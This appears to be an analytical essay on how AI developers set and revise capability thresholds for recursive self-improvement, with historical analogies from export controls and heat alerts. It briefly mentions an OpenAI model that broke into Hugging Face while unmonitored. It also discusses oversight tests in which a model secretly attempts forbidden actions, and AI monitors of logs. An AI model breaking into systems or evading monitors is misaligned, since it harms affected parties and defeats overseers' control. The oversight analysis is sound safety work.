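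Developers watch the speed of AI progress mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Abilities that a developer expected in two years could then arrive in a few months, before its safeguards were ready.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has a threshold for AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. The threshold covers fields where sudden progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research, partly because fast progress there could quickly lead to the other dangers the policy covers.

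Models cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress accelerates dramatically because of automated research. The test for acceleration breaks down into five steps:

1. Anthropic measures or forecasts how fast AI's overall capabilities are improving.
2. It estimates how fast they would be improving if AI made no significant contribution to AI research.
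3. It finds the fastest progress it has seen, over at least three model generations, without such a contribution.
4. It checks whether the current rate is at least double both of those rates.
5. It considers whether automation could plausibly explain much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing, and whether the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Using three generations presumably prevents one unusually good release from setting the record. Since a forecast is enough, Anthropic could declare the threshold crossed before the acceleration appears in any finished model.

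Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. In a normal year, developers might use three times as much compute while their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these gains are worth a ninefold increase in compute. At double the rate, two such years of progress fit into one, and because the gains multiply, the result is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. (An 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate.)

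Most of the extra progress would have to come from better algorithms, because AI researchers can't build chip factories quickly. If compute still grew threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which equals three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily double the rate of AI progress, as Anthropic points out. Researchers also need computers for their experiments. For example, if progress rises with the square root of research effort while computing power stays fixed, researchers would have to get four times as much done to double the rate.

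### Faster than before, or faster than without AI?

In April, the test in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) was whether progress was double the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. It made no comparison with past progress. The expected rate is a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what would be happening now if one thing were different. A historical baseline is what happened in an earlier period. Climate scientists use both. They can compare this summer with the summers of 1961–1990, or with simulated summers in a world without human greenhouse gas emissions.

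The two baselines disagree if progress is steady but would have slowed sharply without AI. For example, AI tools might make up for a shortage of chips and for researchers having already made the easier discoveries. Anthropic decided in July that such a case does not cross the threshold. It reasoned that the trend may well continue at the same pace if AI's help keeps offsetting the slowdown from other causes, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement.

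Let *r* be the current rate of progress, *c* the rate expected without AI's help, and *h* the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much. In April, the condition was *r* ≥ 2*c*. Since July it has been

*r* ≥ 2 × max(*c*, *h*)

In the following invented cases, a ninefold gain counts as one normal year of progress, *h* is one normal year per year, and the other conditions hold.

| Case | Yearly gain without AI's help | Actual yearly gain | April test | July test |
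|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles a normal rate | 9-fold (1 normal year) | 81-fold (2 normal years) | fires | fires |
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 3-fold (0.5) | 9-fold (1) | fires | does not fire |
| AI more than makes up for a slowdown | 3-fold (0.5) | 27-fold (1.5) | fires | does not fire |
| Investment boom, with some help from AI | 27-fold (1.5) | 81-fold (2) | does not fire | does not fire |

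The last case shows why Anthropic kept the counterfactual baseline as well. A purely historical test would fire in that case, even though the boom caused most of the speedup. With both baselines, *h* acts as a minimum. The trigger cannot fire until progress is twice as fast as the old record, however much of the research AI is doing, just as a station on the Indian plains has to reach 40 °C before its departure from normal counts.

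The July decision makes sense for a test of acceleration, but it leaves a gap. When AI makes up for a slowdown, it is responsible for half of all progress, and the pace stays steady only because the two effects cancel out. If the chip shortage ended and AI still doubled the pace, the yearly gain would jump from 9-fold to 81-fold without any improvement in the models' research ability. A developer would want its safeguards in place before then. Anthropic mentions that earlier thresholds with lighter safeguards might be sensible, and AI's share of the research would be a natural basis for one.

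In April, Anthropic also required only that the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, but since July this has to seem likely. Both changes make the threshold harder to cross. Anthropic revised the threshold twice within four months and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### OpenAI's fixed year

OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which it is rewriting, uses 2024 as a fixed reference period for its self-improvement thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High threshold, which a model reaches if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to "those researchers' 2024 baseline". A researcher who joined straight from university in 2026 has no such baseline, so OpenAI would have to estimate one.

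The Critical threshold has two alternative indicators. One is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The other is a model that brings about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and can sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

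A fivefold acceleration is far more than Anthropic's doubling. If 2024 was a normal year in Anthropic's sense, with a ninefold gain, progress at five times that rate would produce a gain of 9^5, or about 59,000-fold, in a year, and almost sixteenfold in three months. Progress could run at three or four times its 2024 speed indefinitely without meeting this part of OpenAI's threshold.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the threshold as too permissive and impossible to measure. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, has no way to tell whether two improvements are equivalent, and doesn't specify how long "several months" is. These complaints are fair because a company could call a large improvement an ordinary update, or divide it among four small releases, and nobody would have an agreed way to show that the company was wrong.

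The proposed remedy is to halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. This would replace a limit on speed with an absolute limit on ability. If two months means about 330 working hours, a horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months would reach two months in about thirteen months, around the end of 2027. METR's horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the date by about four months either way.

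This limit would be much easier to check, but it would trigger at the same level of ability whether AI took one year or ten to reach it. Speed matters because people need time to prepare.

Google DeepMind has used "historical rates" of AI progress as its baseline, without naming a year. This could mean the years before AI helped with research, or the past few years. Suppose the pace of progress rises by 25% a year. It would double relative to a fixed baseline in a little over three years. But it would always be about 1.5 times the average of the previous three years, so a trigger set at double that average would never fire, even if the pace kept rising for decades. Naming specific years as the baseline would avoid this problem.

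### The years without AI's help are running out

Anthropic's historical baseline can only come from years when AI contributed little to AI research. As AI does more of that research, new years stop qualifying, and the most recent usable years fall further into the past. Even 2024 may have been slightly affected, since many programmers already had AI assistants. If those assistants sped up progress that year by 10%, progress would have to reach 5.5 times the unaided pace to meet OpenAI's fivefold test.

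An old baseline can still be useful. The WMO still measures global warming against 1850–1900, because a degree means the same now as it did then. AI tests do not stay useful for as long. Models from 2023 fail nearly all of today's hardest tests, while today's models get nearly everything right on tests from 2023. To compare the speed of progress in the two periods, researchers have to link a series of different tests, and any error in the links affects the ratio between the two speeds.

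The counterfactual baseline doesn't go out of date in the same way, but nobody can observe it. A company could try to estimate it by taking AI tools away from randomly chosen teams for a month and measuring how much less they get done. But those teams would be out of practice and working on code that AI had written, in a company that had hired fewer people because it had AI. They would probably do worse than a team that had never had AI, so the experiment would overstate how much AI has sped things up. It would also measure team output, which doesn't translate directly into the pace of progress.

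Climate scientists know the physics well enough to simulate a world without emissions, but no one has a comparable theory of how fast researchers make discoveries. As the years usable as a baseline get further in the past, a company that applies Anthropic's test will have to rely more on its employees' guesses about what they could have done without AI, and those employees may want the company to keep going.

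### How close is the threshold?

METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to measuring what the threshold requires. Its central estimate, that progress had roughly doubled, matches Anthropic's figure, but the interval of 1.3 to 3 times is too wide to show whether the threshold was met.

METR's reference period, March 2024 to October 2025, also isn't quite the one in the policy. If Anthropic's fastest sustained progress before AI helped was 20% faster than progress in METR's period, the ratio falls to about 1.7. If AI had already sped up progress in METR's period by 10%, the ratio to an unaided pace rises to 2.2. Even a clear doubling would count only if automated research plausibly explained much of it.

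Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also described a change of pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that "drastically fast" progress began around the summer, and argued for slowing down so that safety work could keep up. The July revision probably makes little difference here, because it excludes only steady progress and Amodei described an acceleration. The remaining dispute is about whether the pace of progress has doubled, and why.

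OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop. An automated researcher need not be better than the best people, so OpenAI could build one without passing its Critical threshold.

### Limiting the speed itself

Safeguards that start when progress accelerates may come too late if each model arrives only weeks after the last. A rule can instead limit the speed directly. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation for frontier AI that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The outline also covers risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and the overall pace of AI development.

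Anthropic is experimenting with a small version of this speed limit. For fourteen days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

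A waiting period doesn't require an estimate of the normal rate of progress, and it has more effect as progress gets faster. Suppose each model depends on its predecessor's help. A 14-day wait then lengthens a 180-day generation by 8% and a 28-day generation by half. However fast the research becomes, a 14-day wait limits it to about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait to about six, and a 90-day wait to about four.

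The real effect would be smaller, because Anthropic can keep using its older models during the wait. A company could also make its models improve more with each generation. The rule applies only to a model that "advances the frontier", so its baseline moves. If the frontier means the best model at any company, a developer slightly behind the leader would not have to wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a fourteen-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now compares Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. Häggström supposes that the dangerous part of AI development would take about six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would add at most 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly twelve to eighteen months,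 which is enough time to build and test some safeguards. A voluntary two-week wait mainly shows that a company can follow such a rule.

Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei mainly wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters.

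A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would let the US government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take eighteen months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). At the current pace, METR's time horizons would double five times in those eighteen months, making them 32 times as long.

A legal limit on the speed of AI progress fixes the permitted rate but lets the permitted level rise every year. If the law allows a threefold gain each year, the permitted level after five years is 243 times the starting level. Such a limit gives people time to adapt and build safeguards, but it would eventually allow any ability. To keep AI from gaining a particular ability before the safeguards are ready, a government would still need a capability threshold.

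### Limits relative to people

OpenAI published its own proposal within hours of Amodei's. Its first principle is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Its second is that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. In a statement on X that Landymore quotes, Sam Altman added that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures increases "and as human capabilities grow".

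The proposal limits intelligence as well as particular dangerous abilities because OpenAI doubts that alignment is enough to keep AI under human control. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes its reasoning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A model might pursue exactly the goals its developers intended and still make decisions that nobody could check.

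If *H* is human ability and *m* is the margin by which AI may exceed it, the proposal amounts to

limit at time *t* = *H*(*t*) + *m*(*t*)

Both terms can move. The margin would grow with confidence in safety methods, so a better method of controlling models could raise the limit. A competitor's stronger model would not raise it, which makes this very different from a threshold that follows the frontier. But confidence is a matter of judgement, and a company that wants to train a bigger model may become confident too easily.

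Unaided human ability seems like a steadier baseline, since brains change very little in a decade. But people increasingly work with AI. If "human capabilities" include what people can do with the latest model, each new model raises the baseline, and with it the limit on the next model. The proposal would be much stricter if *H* meant people without AI, or with the tools of a fixed year, as in OpenAI's rule on biological weapons.

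Thresholds that compare AI with a job have a related problem. When AI takes over part of a researcher's work, the researcher moves on to the parts that AI can't yet do, so a company that asks each year whether AI could replace its whole research staff is comparing it with a harder job each time. Falling prices can make a threshold easier to meet. A model that could replace Anthropic's researchers at twenty times their cost would not meet the first part of its threshold, but if the price of running the model fell tenfold a year, it would qualify after about seven months with the same abilities.

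OpenAI has not yet put numbers on its limits. Constantin notes that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be and leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Stephen Downes, who writes about technology and education, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." That is accurate for now, because a limit that can rise and has no starting value rules nothing out. The principle would mean something if developers agreed on a first threshold and a test for passing it.

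OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is the inverse of their geometric mean. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is again 4.

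In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is a good way to track progress in AI. He also published OpenAI's internal scores, though they help competitors see where the company stands.

Perplexity has an advantage over training compute, because a developer that finds a more efficient algorithm gets a better score from the same number of operations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes Tenobrus, of METR, who isn't sure that perplexity is exactly right for pacing AI but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute.

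But Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from letting a model reason before it answers, as Faisal reports. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. Perplexity is therefore easier to use for tracking one company's progress than for enforcing a shared limit.

Perplexity is an even worse way to compare AI with people. Fairly small language models already predict the next word better than people do, and nobody would call them superintelligent. A perplexity limit would therefore be an absolute threshold for AI. Someone would have to decide separately which score counts as "too far above people", and revise that decision as training and reasoning methods change.

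OpenAI's test for passing the first threshold avoids some of this difficulty. It compares the model with a specific human ability, oversight, by checking whether developers can still reliably keep track of what the model is doing. Evaluators can test that without measuring intelligence in general. For example, they could have a model secretly attempt forbidden actions and count how many its overseers catch. Here too, the result depends on what help the overseers get. Anthropic plans to use AI to search the logs of its own AI development for problems, since there will be far too much for people to read. If overseers catch 95% of the forbidden actions with an AI monitor and 40% without one, the model passes only if the monitor is trustworthy.

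## Do fixed thresholds stay where they were set?

An absolute threshold stays fixed unless the people in charge of it change it. If they raise it every time technology catches up, it behaves like a threshold with a moving baseline. The European Commission faces the choice of whether to raise its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The United States faced the same choice for more than a decade with its limits on exporting fast computers, and raised them nearly a thousandfold.

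### From 195 to 190,000

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to control sales to other countries. According to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, the arrangement began with a list of the ten or so fastest machines, a relative threshold based on rank. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a fixed threshold of 195 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second).

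MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated it from a computer's hardware alone, using a formula that adjusted for the type of operation and the length of the numbers. The limit of 195 was a little above the top speed of the Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s. MTOPS measures speed, whereas the FLOP limits on AI apply to the total arithmetic in a training run. A computer running at 190,000 MTOPS would need about 1.7 million years to perform 10^25 operations.

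*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, describes the later steps. The table gives the speeds above which exporters needed a licence to sell to countries such as Russia and China.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
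| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Other official documents agree on the main figures. The Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) confirms the 28,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) confirms the last two limits and counts seven revisions since 1993. (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress.)

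From 1991 to 2002 the limit doubled about once a year on average. If it had stayed at its 1991 level of 195 MTOPS, virtually all new computers would have exceeded it. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times that level.

*Finding Common Ground* (1991), a report by a National Academies expert panel, had warned that desktop computers would soon count as supercomputers under the rules of the time, and that the number of sites to police would rise from a few hundred to tens of thousands. It favoured a relative threshold, such as the most powerful *n* per cent of computers, similar to the percentile that Sara Hooker proposed for AI models in 2024. It also suggested that controls on each product should expire after a set time, from two years for cheap machines to ten for the most expensive, unless a government agency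 objected. The government instead kept a fixed number and continued to revise it.

### What the market sells and what weapons need

Officials could justify a limit by looking at which computers they could still control or at how much computing power weapons work required.

On the first view, a limit is pointless if it is below the speed of computers that anyone can already get. Goodman and colleagues called such computers uncontrollable because they are small and cheap, many dealers sell them, and their owners can often upgrade them without telling the maker. They assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale. In mid-1995 the fastest uncontrollable computers ran at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues expected the top speed to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

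On the second view, officials find the minimum computing power a military task requires and set the limit just below it. Goodman and colleagues asked the people who did this work what they needed. Requirements started at around 7,000 MTOPS for one group of research tasks, including acoustic sensor development, and at around 10,000 for a group of military operations, including detailed weather forecasts.

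The minimum computing power needed for a given task never rises, and it tends to fall as methods improve. Engineers with a faster computer will usually run a more detailed simulation, but the old simulation needs no more computing power than before. A limit meant to keep a particular task out of reach should therefore stay where it is or come down, for the same reason that a compute threshold tied to a fixed AI ability has to come down.

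In 1996 the two views happened to agree. The government chose a limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, which was above the power of computers that the market had made uncontrollable and just below the power needed for the first large group of military tasks. This agreement could last only a year or two, because uncontrollable computers were about to pass 7,000 MTOPS and then 10,000. After that, a government could raise the limit or keep one it could no longer enforce. Goodman and colleagues thought the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon was already beyond control.

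A limit that follows the market is a relative threshold. Goodman and colleagues expected the fastest uncontrollable computers to keep pace, for at least a couple of years, with the median of the world's 500 most powerful installations. A limit set at that speed would always cover about 250 installations, regardless of what those machines could do. It would therefore work like a longer version of the list of ten machines that the government had replaced with a numerical limit.

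How much a computer helps a weapons programme also depends on what else the programme has, such as test data. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes an Energy Department study of how countries such as China, India and Pakistan could use fast computers to improve their nuclear programmes. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear devices in May 1998, and the study indicated that data from the tests might let them make better use of computers rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Because the same computers had become more dangerous, a government that based its limit on danger would have had a reason to lower it that year, though it probably could not have enforced the lower limit.

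### Did the evidence support the increases?

GAO's auditors examined the increases several times and were critical each time. In 1998 they found that the Stanford study had offered no empirical evidence that computers at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study suggested that a model became hard to track once a certain number of units were in use, but that number could be anything from 200 to several thousand. Officials also couldn't explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 if everything below 4,000 was beyond control. The government had not analysed the threat that the exports might pose.

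GAO also found that countries such as Russia and China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. This doesn't fully address the study's main concern, which was that American machines would pass from one owner to the next. After the 1996 change, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

By 2000 the limit had a different problem, because people had linked ordinary computers into clusters that exceeded it. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. GAO called the controls ineffective, but it also found the President's reasons for relaxing them inadequate. These findings are compatible, because even if a limit no longer works well, the government should know what a higher one would allow.

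Congress had tried to ensure this with a law passed for fiscal year 1998. Before raising the limit, the President had to report whether other countries sold computers between the old limit and the new one, what military uses such computers had, and how those uses would affect national security.

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS shows how little this requirement achieved. The increase began with a letter from an industry coalition in August 2001. In December the President predicted in his report that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips, which ran at close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002, and he named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was producing such a server in May 2002. The Commerce Department did not formally study foreign supply because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally.

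The report contained little on military uses and did not assess the effect on national security. Defense Department officials told GAO that the administration had based the number on the market and on what it thought it could control, not on military uses. The Energy Department had found in 2001 that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers, yet the new limit was 19 times as high.

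The State Department told GAO that clusters had made the limit pointless anyway. Commerce's advisers had reported the 70,000 MTOPS clusters in May 1999. If clusters doubled in speed every year after that, they passed 190,000 MTOPS before the end of 2001. The argument wasn't conclusive, because the Defense Department disputed that a cluster was as useful as a single machine of the same speed. But it was stronger than a forecast that had already failed, and the President's report didn't use it.

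Waiting a year would have done exporters little harm. In 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 applications to export computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and it approved 15 of them. This suggests the old limit was blocking very few sales, although licences usually came with conditions on where the buyer could keep the computer and how they could use it. The government struggled to enforce these conditions. In China, where the authorities decided when inspectors could visit, more than 700 checks were outstanding.

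When the United States raised its threshold to 190,000 MTOPS, the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates export controls, were still at 28,000, but they soon followed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records that the group raised the threshold on its list to 190,000 in December 2002. In December 2005 the group replaced MTOPS with a new unit, after years of complaints that MTOPS no longer reflected how computers worked.

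The market argument was reasonable in principle, as it was for the 2025 export rule on AI models. But it was a judgement about what the government could prevent, and the work on weapons was no less dangerous. An AI company that raises a capability threshold because many models have passed it would need to show that its safeguards no longer prevent anything, which is much harder to establish.

### Stock market halts and coral alerts

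Sometimes a fixed threshold needs to move because its meaning has changed. After the crash of October 1987, the New York Stock Exchange adopted a rule that halted trading for an hour if the Dow Jones index fell 250 points in a day. That was about 12% when the rule began in 1988. The index then more than tripled, but the exchange raised the limits only to 350 points for a first halt and 550 for a second. On 27 October 1997, a fall of 554 points, or about 7%, set off both halts and closed the market early.

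In 1998 the exchange changed to percentages, with the first halt at 10%. The old rule had become stricter every year without anyone deciding that it should, and the change restored roughly its original severity. A moving baseline suits this case because investors' losses depend on the percentage. By contrast, a computer that can simulate a nuclear explosion doesn't become less useful for that purpose when other computers get faster.

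The US government's coral bleaching alerts kept their old thresholds and gained new ones. NOAA, which runs the alerts, adds up heat stress over twelve weeks. A week at 2 °C above the normal temperature of the warmest month counts as two "degree heating weeks". Alert Level 1 starts at 4, when significant bleaching is likely, and Level 2 at 8, when corals are likely to start dying. In 2023 some reefs went so far past 8 that Level 2 no longer conveyed how severe the heat stress was, so NOAA added Levels 3, 4 and 5, which start at 12, 16 and 20.

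A reef at nine degree heating weeks still gets a Level 2 alert. If NOAA had instead raised the Level 2 threshold to 12, the alerts would have been easier to manage, but reef managers would have lost a warning at heat that still kills corals.

### Anthropic's autonomy threshold

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. A model that reached it needed ASL-3 safeguards, the company's stricter set of protections. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test more and prepare safeguards faster, but reaching it would no longer require ASL-3 safeguards.

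So the required protection for a model at that level fell. Anthropic said it had chosen the threshold to have something in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that these abilities didn't require ASL-3. It added a new threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research, which it considered a more serious danger.

The old threshold was not yet about to bind, but it wasn't far off. The policy's benchmark was tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. METR's longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. At the sevenfold yearly growth that METR's figures imply, models would have reached two hours that summer and eight hours by the spring of 2026. (METR's tasks differ from Anthropic's, so this is only a rough guide.)

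Still, this looks more like a correction than an evasion. Anthropic describes the original tasks as placeholders, and its reason for the change was the danger, not the cost of the safeguards. The change may also have made little practical difference, because Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 over the risk of biological weapons, probably before the old threshold would have required it.

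Elsewhere in the policy, the same revision loosened some requirements and tightened others. Anthropic lengthened the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six, saying that frequent testing left its teams too little time to improve the tests. The longer interval makes it easier for a model to cross a threshold unnoticed. Anthropic also made it harder for a model to do so by requiring an argument that the model was far enough from each threshold, when previously passing a fixed set of tests had been enough.

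A smaller revision in May 2025 is more troubling. ASL-3 requires security against theft, and the previous version had exempted only theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May, Anthropic widened the exemption to cover all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. About a week later, it applied ASL-3 for the first time. Anthropic had left the threshold unchanged but made the required security easier to achieve just before the company needed it.

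Anthropic argued that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. This reasoning may be right, but Anthropic could have worked it out in 2024, when it rewrote the security standard. The timing suggests that the approaching deadline at least prompted the change.

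### The novel-weapons threshold

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has since narrowed and reworded the threshold, most recently in May 2026. To meet it, a model must now be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists for a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates.

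The new threshold seems harder to reach than the 2025 version. If a model let a state programme finish in two years instead of four, but the programme still needed its best scientist, the model would probably have given substantial help without replacing anybody. But the 2023 baseline in the new wording keeps the threshold from rising as other models improve. Part of the difference may also date from Anthropic's complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026.

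The only reason Anthropic gave for the May revision was "to better track the threat model of concern". The company didn't say whether any existing model would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one, so outsiders can't tell whether the change spared it any work.

However, Anthropic had fairly little at stake, which gave it less reason to move the threshold. At this threshold, the company plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and share policy recommendations with governments. Its recommendation for the industry is far more demanding and includes security against much stronger attackers, but Anthropic has not promised to follow it alone.

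Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which it revised twice in 2026, was closer to binding. On 10 February Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as a crossing would have required. Acting early is good evidence that a company isn't using the uncertainty to avoid its obligations.

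### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework on 18 August 2026, eleven days after it said that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks. The timing looks bad at first. According to Constantin, OpenAI explained that the old framework, written mostly in 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

But OpenAI tightened its safeguards at once instead of waiting for the new version, and on 1 September it still used the old definition to classify Astra as Critical. If OpenAI had been trying to escape the rule, it would have published the new definition first.

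The safeguards also became stricter. OpenAI's new monitoring system checks every token a model produces and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI has applied it since 7 August whenever Astra uses tools. It also made the system mandatory for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. That requirement is a relative threshold with a fixed baseline, so every later model that matches or beats Sol will need the monitoring, even if its abilities are ordinary by then.

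OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face that summer because it had underestimated what the model could do. The old framework's failure had little to do with where the Critical threshold was set. A safeguard that starts only when a model is known to be dangerous will always be vulnerable to such mistakes. That is a good reason to rewrite the framework so that safeguards start earlier, but not to raise the thresholds.

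OpenAI has another reason to revise it. Critical is the top level, so once Astra had reached it, every stronger model would reach it too, and the framework could no longer distinguish among them. OpenAI could solve this as NOAA did, by adding a level above Critical and leaving Critical unchanged. Raising Critical until Astra fell below it would also restore the distinction, but OpenAI would lose safeguards on abilities it had considered severe enough to pause for.

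### Telling a correction from an evasion

The timing of a change is weak evidence on its own, because people often find the faults in a rule when it is about to apply and they have to work out exactly what it means. The stock exchange was right to change its rule, even though the halts had already been triggered. Timing is stronger evidence when the same people had an earlier chance to find the fault, as with Anthropic's rule on insiders, and weaker when they had already called the threshold provisional.

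The stated reason is more informative, especially if outsiders can check it. Anyone could calculate that 550 points had become a fall of only 7%, and GAO could call ten companies and ask whether they made a certain server. The reason "to better track the threat model" gives outsiders almost nothing to check. The content of the reason also matters. New evidence that an ability is less dangerous than people thought can justify a higher threshold, but evidence that the ability has become common, or that the safeguards are expensive, doesn't change how dangerous the ability is.

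A long series of revisions can reveal a pattern that a single revision cannot. The US computer limits were revised seven times and rose every time. If officials were only correcting errors, and were as likely to have set a limit too low as too high, seven increases in a row would happen by chance once in 128 times. The limits rose because they were following a growing market. Anthropic's record is more mixed, since it has added thresholds as well as loosening them, and it is too short to support much of a conclusion.

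The most direct test is to apply both versions of the rule to the same models. The 1998 law required something similar, since the President had to consider what computers between the old limit and the new one could do. An AI company could list the models that would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one, and publish the list with the safeguards each model would lose. If the list is empty, the revision has not yet removed safeguards from any model. If it includes the company's next product, the company should have to show that the product's abilities are less dangerous than it used to think.

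Readers will be able to apply a simple version of this test to OpenAI's rewritten framework. Astra is Critical under the old definition, so they can ask whether it would still be Critical under the new one and, if not, which of its safeguards OpenAI would be free to remove.

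## Does the harm change as the baseline moves?

An AI capability can become less dangerous without changing if people learn to protect themselves against it, and a higher threshold would then be justified. Whether a moving baseline is safe therefore depends on vulnerability, meaning how much harm a given hazard does to the people who face it. A threshold meant to protect people should move only as much as their vulnerability changes.

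A heat threshold that moves with the baseline keeps the original protection only if people's tolerance has risen by as many degrees as the baseline since officials set the threshold. If tolerance has risen less, the threshold is too high by the difference. If tolerance hasn't risen at all, the threshold should have stayed where it was, and if people have become more vulnerable, it should have come down.

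Thresholds for heat warnings and AI safeguards have to account for whether the harm changes as the baseline moves, because they trigger protection. The Met Office's heat wave definition doesn't have to, because it only describes the weather.

### A heat index with a fixed and a moving baseline

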